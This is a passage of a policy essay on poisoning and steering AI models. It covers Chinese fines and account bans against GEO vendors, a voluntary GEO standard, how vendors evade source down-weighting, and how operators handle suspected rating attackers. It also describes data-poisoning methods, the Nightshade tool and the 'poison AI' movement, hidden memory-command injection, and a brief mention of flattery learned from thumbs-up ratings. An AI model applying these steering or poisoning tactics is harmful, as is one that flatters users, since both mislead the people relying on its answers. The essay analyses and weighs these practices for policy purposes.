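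The Hangzhou case concerned fake posts on a social platform, not chatbots' answers. But the court treated the platform's collection of authentic posts as an interest protected by competition law, and an AI company might make a similar claim about the material it retrieves. Shen thinks flooding a model with false content could count as unfair competition against the company that runs it.

These penalties are small compared with what the trade can earn. 霞光AI实验室's *GEO黑幕揭开之后的三个月* (2026) reports that some vendors charged a little over 1,000 yuan a month to publish 300 to 500 AI-written articles a day, at less than 0.1 yuan an article. A fine of 50,000 yuan would be about one month's fees from 50 such clients. The article relies largely on an interview with a more expensive competitor, who has a reason to emphasize how cheap the others are. Still, the fine would be a large expense for a vendor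 with only a few clients, and it may lose more money from bad publicity.

### Seventy-five thousand accounts

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, acted against far more people than the courts and market regulators did. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】網信辦就AI應用亂象開展四個月整治行動，關注AI數據投毒等問題* (2026) reported the launch of the regulator's four-month campaign on 30 April. The first phase's targets included data poisoning, unregistered models, weak safety checks and missing labels on AI-generated content. The second phase dealt with what people publish using AI.

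| Record from 2026 | Reported result | Connection with poisoning or steering |
|---|---|---|
| Market regulator's model cases, February | Five cases | Other misuse, such as trading on DeepSeek's name |
| Internet campaign, first phase | Over 26,000 accounts and nine open datasets | One target among several, with no separate count |
| Baifu, June | 50,000 yuan fine | Steering with false claims |
| Internet campaign, second phase | Over 49,000 accounts | Nearly all the published examples are other misuse |
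| Shenzhen vendor, October | 50,000 yuan fine | Steering with false claims |
| Hangzhou judgment | 100,000 yuan in compensation | Fake posts on a social platform |

The February cases came before the broadcast. National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026) describes one in which a company paid a 5,000 yuan fine for using DeepSeek's name and logo to promote unrelated software.

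The campaign's two phases involved about 75,000 accounts in total, but nobody outside the regulator can say how many of their owners had tried to poison or steer an AI system. In its July summary, the regulator neither names the nine datasets nor explains what was wrong with them. They may have contained poisoned data, or only material that Chinese law forbids.

Its September summary gives examples from the second phase, including fake disaster footage, celebrities' faces in vulgar videos and rewritten versions of classic novels. The examples closest to steering are accounts that advertised software for automatically running other accounts, imitating real people and posting comments. Such software can produce Sybil accounts, though the summary doesn't mention any attempt to influence a chatbot. The regulator replaced part of each account's name with asterisks, which spares the owners some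 embarrassment but also prevents journalists from finding them and asking for their side.

### The GEO standard of September 2026

Between 9 and 14 September, the China Association of Commercial Advertising issued a five-part standard for generative engine optimisation (GEO), which Search Engine Journal has described in detail. One part defines GEO and distinguishes it from search engine optimisation. The others cover how to grade vendors, how to price and measure their work, which source material they can rely on, and how they must run their services.

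The standard restricts the material GEO vendors use, their methods and their promises. Vendors must rate the quality of their sources, correct errors, follow stricter rules in regulated industries and keep records that an auditor can follow. The standard bans certain tactics outright and forbids vendors to promise effects that the technology can't deliver, such as "absolute control of model output". Every contract must list the results that the vendor can't promise. Wanting to change what an AI model says doesn't distinguish manipulation from optimisation, because nearly everyone who buys GEO wants that. Payment doesn't distinguish them either, because the standard protects legitimate public relations and paid media.

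The rule on promises mainly protects clients. A vendor could promise little and still publish fake reviews, so the public depends on the rules about sources and tactics for protection.

This standard is voluntary, so no authority can fine a vendor for breaking it. Vendors receive grades from A to D, with a "one-vote veto", a Chinese term that normally means one serious violation outweighs good marks elsewhere. The standard also has force when a client writes it into a contract or a regulator uses it as a reference. Many of the organisations that drafted it work in the businesses it covers, including the advertising group Publicis and the content platforms Zhihu and Sohu. They know the trade well, but they also have an interest in rules that their own work already satisfies.

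Earlier voluntary promises were evidently not enough. Fourteen GEO companies launched a joint initiative in November 2025, and ten companies signed a safety commitment in February 2026, according to 陈. The broadcast followed a month later. datayuan reports in *中国商联数据委牵头起草GEO技术规范,GEO智能营销进入标准化阶段* that another trade association has begun drafting its own GEO standard for retail and wholesale businesses, so a vendor may be able to choose which rules to claim it follows.

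The part on measurement could help with the problem of proof because it requires at least 30 runs for each figure a vendor reports. Repeated runs are needed because an assistant gives different answers to the same question. Suppose a brand really appears in 20% of answers before a campaign and 50% after it. With five runs before and five after, the expected gap is only about one standard error, so an investigator could easily miss the change. With 30 runs each, it is about 2.6 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The investigator would still need the answers from before the campaign, which usually only the vendor has.

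### Vendors who come back

AI companies can give a source less weight without waiting for a regulator. 三易生活 describes what happened when Chinese companies did this. At first their assistants used almost anything, so vendors promoting clients' brands posted large numbers of AI-written articles on platforms open to everyone. The companies then gave more weight to authoritative sources, and the vendors paid local and trade websites to publish the articles instead. When those sites filled up with promotion, the companies changed their rules again and kept them secret. The vendors kept publishing, but their clients' brands stopped appearing in the assistants' answers, and many vendors failed in the summer of 2026. Others built systems that questioned the assistants to work out the new rules.

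This account contains no figures, and the bad publicity, among other things, may have contributed to the failures. But it fits the view that down-weighting makes steering more expensive without ending it. In June, 北京青年报 found that the broadcast had made more people aware of the service, which vendors now sold under names such as "source management".

DeepSeek has gone furthest towards a fixed ranking of sources, according to Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association. He told 北京青年报 that it relies mainly on government sites, brands' registered websites, reports from authoritative institutions and central media, uses licensed local and trade media to check claims, and treats accounts without a news licence as high-risk. However, an employee of a GEO vendor told the newspaper that the company already pays news websites to publish its articles because models give them more weight. Ranking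 sources this way may therefore only shift these payments to higher-ranked publishers.

A banned vendor that relies on open platforms can return even more cheaply. At less than 0.1 yuan an article, republishing 1,000 articles under new names would cost under 100 yuan, plus the price of the accounts.

Copies on other sites remain even if an excluded actor never returns. In Tang and colleagues' study, more than a third of the network's recognisable pages that assistants cited were copies on other sites, which a complete blocklist of its accounts would have missed. Legal sanctions have the same weakness. The European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, but a ban on an outlet doesn't stop others from copying it, and the Pravda network republishes Russian state media. Financial sanctions on such a network's operators could cut off money and hosting, but would not remove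 text that other sites had already copied or a model had already learned.

An operator can block copies of an article by matching their text instead of their address. This would also block a journalist's report that quotes the article to debunk it, unless a person checks the matches.

### Honest people who look like manipulators

Ranking publishers by type excludes some people who have done nothing wrong. The ranking Zhang describes puts a patient who reports a drug's side effects on a personal account in the high-risk group, while it treats a ministry that issues a denial as a core source. Dissidents are especially likely to be excluded because few governments grant them news licences. Chinese journalists and academics, some of whom would benefit, have called for an official whitelist of sources that models should prefer. Wang Sheng of People's Daily Online told 北京青年报 that the aftermath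 of the broadcast was good news for the media because models would favour carefully checked reporting.

Companies can also have criticism removed by reporting it to the platform that hosts it. A leading GEO vendor, which described its work as fully compliant, told 陈 that it can counter a bad review in AI answers, such as one about slow service, by publishing enough positive material to outweigh it. If the client authorises it to deal with the original source, it can also report the post and get it deleted. An assistant's answer may then become more favourable even though nobody has planted a falsehood. Platforms that quickly remove reported posts make this easier.

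When users with minority tastes rate answers, an operator can also mistake them for attackers. If the operator discards their ratings, the model learns even less about what these users want, and they may disagree with it more often in future.

An operator can reduce these harms by excluding flagged users' ratings from training instead of closing their accounts. In the earlier example, closing all 10,940 accounts that the detector flagged would take the product away from 9,990 honest users. Excluding the ratings would let those users keep the product and would remove just as many of the 950 attackers' votes as closing the accounts. The honest users would still lose their say in how the model develops, which matters if many of them share a language or a disability. An operator could check for this by comparing the flagged group with all its users.

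Penalties can also increase with the evidence. An operator might halve the weight of an account's ratings after one warning sign, ignore the ratings after several, and close the account only after someone has reviewed it. A patient attacker could exploit the early stages, but these lighter penalties harm an innocent user much less than an immediate ban would.

Appeals help only users who know about the penalty and object to it. Suppose the operator closes all 10,940 accounts, half of the owners appeal, and reviewers judge 90% of the appeals correctly. About 4,500 honest users get their accounts back, along with nearly 50 attackers. About 5,500 honest users remain banned, and only 14% of the accounts still closed belong to attackers. At ten minutes an appeal, the reviewers would need about 900 hours. The operator would do better to have a person check cases before closing accounts, or to require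 stronger evidence for closing them.

Explaining a penalty can also help attackers avoid detection next time. An operator could tell the user which of their actions led to the penalty without revealing the threshold or the other signals. An honest user could then respond to the specific accusation, but an attacker with hundreds of accounts would still learn something by comparing the notices.

### Poisoning as protest

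Some people poison data openly and think they are right to do it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement that aims to put so much bad material in future chatbots' training data that nobody will trust them. Some supporters want to flood the internet with misleading AI-written text, while others discuss uploading corrupted files. They hope unreliable models will discourage companies from scraping creative work or building ever larger systems.

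Researchers at the University of Chicago designed Nightshade, a more precise tool for artists. It alters a picture's pixels so slightly that people hardly notice, but a model in training may process a picture of a dog, captioned "dog", as a picture of a cat. After training on enough of these, an image generator produces cats when users ask for dogs. The designers reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the output of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for a given prompt, because few training pictures show any one subject. They proposed Nightshade as a last defence against scrapers that ignore artists' requests not to collect their work.

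The case for the artists rests mainly on consent. An artist who alters his own picture and posts it on his own website has not broken into anything, and visitors see the picture he intended. A developer can avoid the damage completely by leaving the picture out of the training data, and the artist, unlike a GEO vendor, would welcome having his site on a blocklist.

Critics reply that protesters who poison data may fail to affect the companies they are angry with and instead harm people who scraped nothing. TechRadar points out that large AI companies filter their data, which makes commercial chatbots hard to poison. Specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower datasets and have fewer checks.

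This objection is much stronger against false text than against Nightshade. A hospital's system has little reason to learn from fantasy illustrations, but it might well learn from invented medical advice. People can also read that advice themselves, and an assistant can retrieve it the day it appears, without any training, so it can mislead readers who never took anything from an artist.

Nightshade can still affect bystanders. Someone may copy an altered picture to another site or include it in an open dataset without recording that the artist objected. A small research group that downloads the dataset could then train on the altered picture without having ignored anyone's request. Nightshade's designers also found that its effects spread to related subjects, so users can get bad results for prompts that the artist never targeted. If artists published a machine-readable notice with each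 picture, careful developers could exclude those pictures, although copies could lose the notice.

### Intent, deception, harm or consent

The people whom operators might exclude have done quite different things.

| Conduct | Meant to change a model | Deceives people | Can harm others | Oversteps permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing ratings to promote a vendor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the site's rules |
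| Paying for accurate articles | Yes | If nobody discloses the payment | Less likely | Usually not |
| Upvoting flattering answers | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hiding a memory command behind a "Summarize with AI" button | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Posting an altered picture on the artist's own site | Yes | Not its viewers | Yes | No |
| Flooding forums with falsehoods to ruin chatbots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |

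A rule excluding everyone who intends to change a model would cover the artist and every company that writes a web page hoping assistants will cite it. It would also be hard to apply. Fu Zhong told 北京青年报 that many people in the GEO trade don't think they are doing anything illegal, so a rule that covered only people who knew they were doing wrong would miss a lot of harmful work.

When someone's input causes harm, an operator has good reason to reduce that person's influence but little reason to punish them. OpenAI could sensibly give less weight to thumbs-up clicks after they seemed to favour flattery, but banning the users who clicked would have been absurd, because a signal can be misleading without anyone being guilty.

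Bans and fines need to be based on a wrongful act that the accused can dispute with evidence. Deception and lack of permission meet this condition better than intent does. Baifu could have produced a source for its 49% figure if it had one, and a marketer can show where a user agreed to the memory command if the user did. Because an honest person can repeat a falsehood, regulators could ask for a correction first and penalise those who refuse or who invented the claim. Intent can then affect how severe the penalty is.

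If an artist refuses consent, a developer has a reason to exclude his pictures, but not to punish him for posting them. Refusing consent doesn't excuse a protester who plants false medical advice on a public forum, because he puts readers at risk without their consent.
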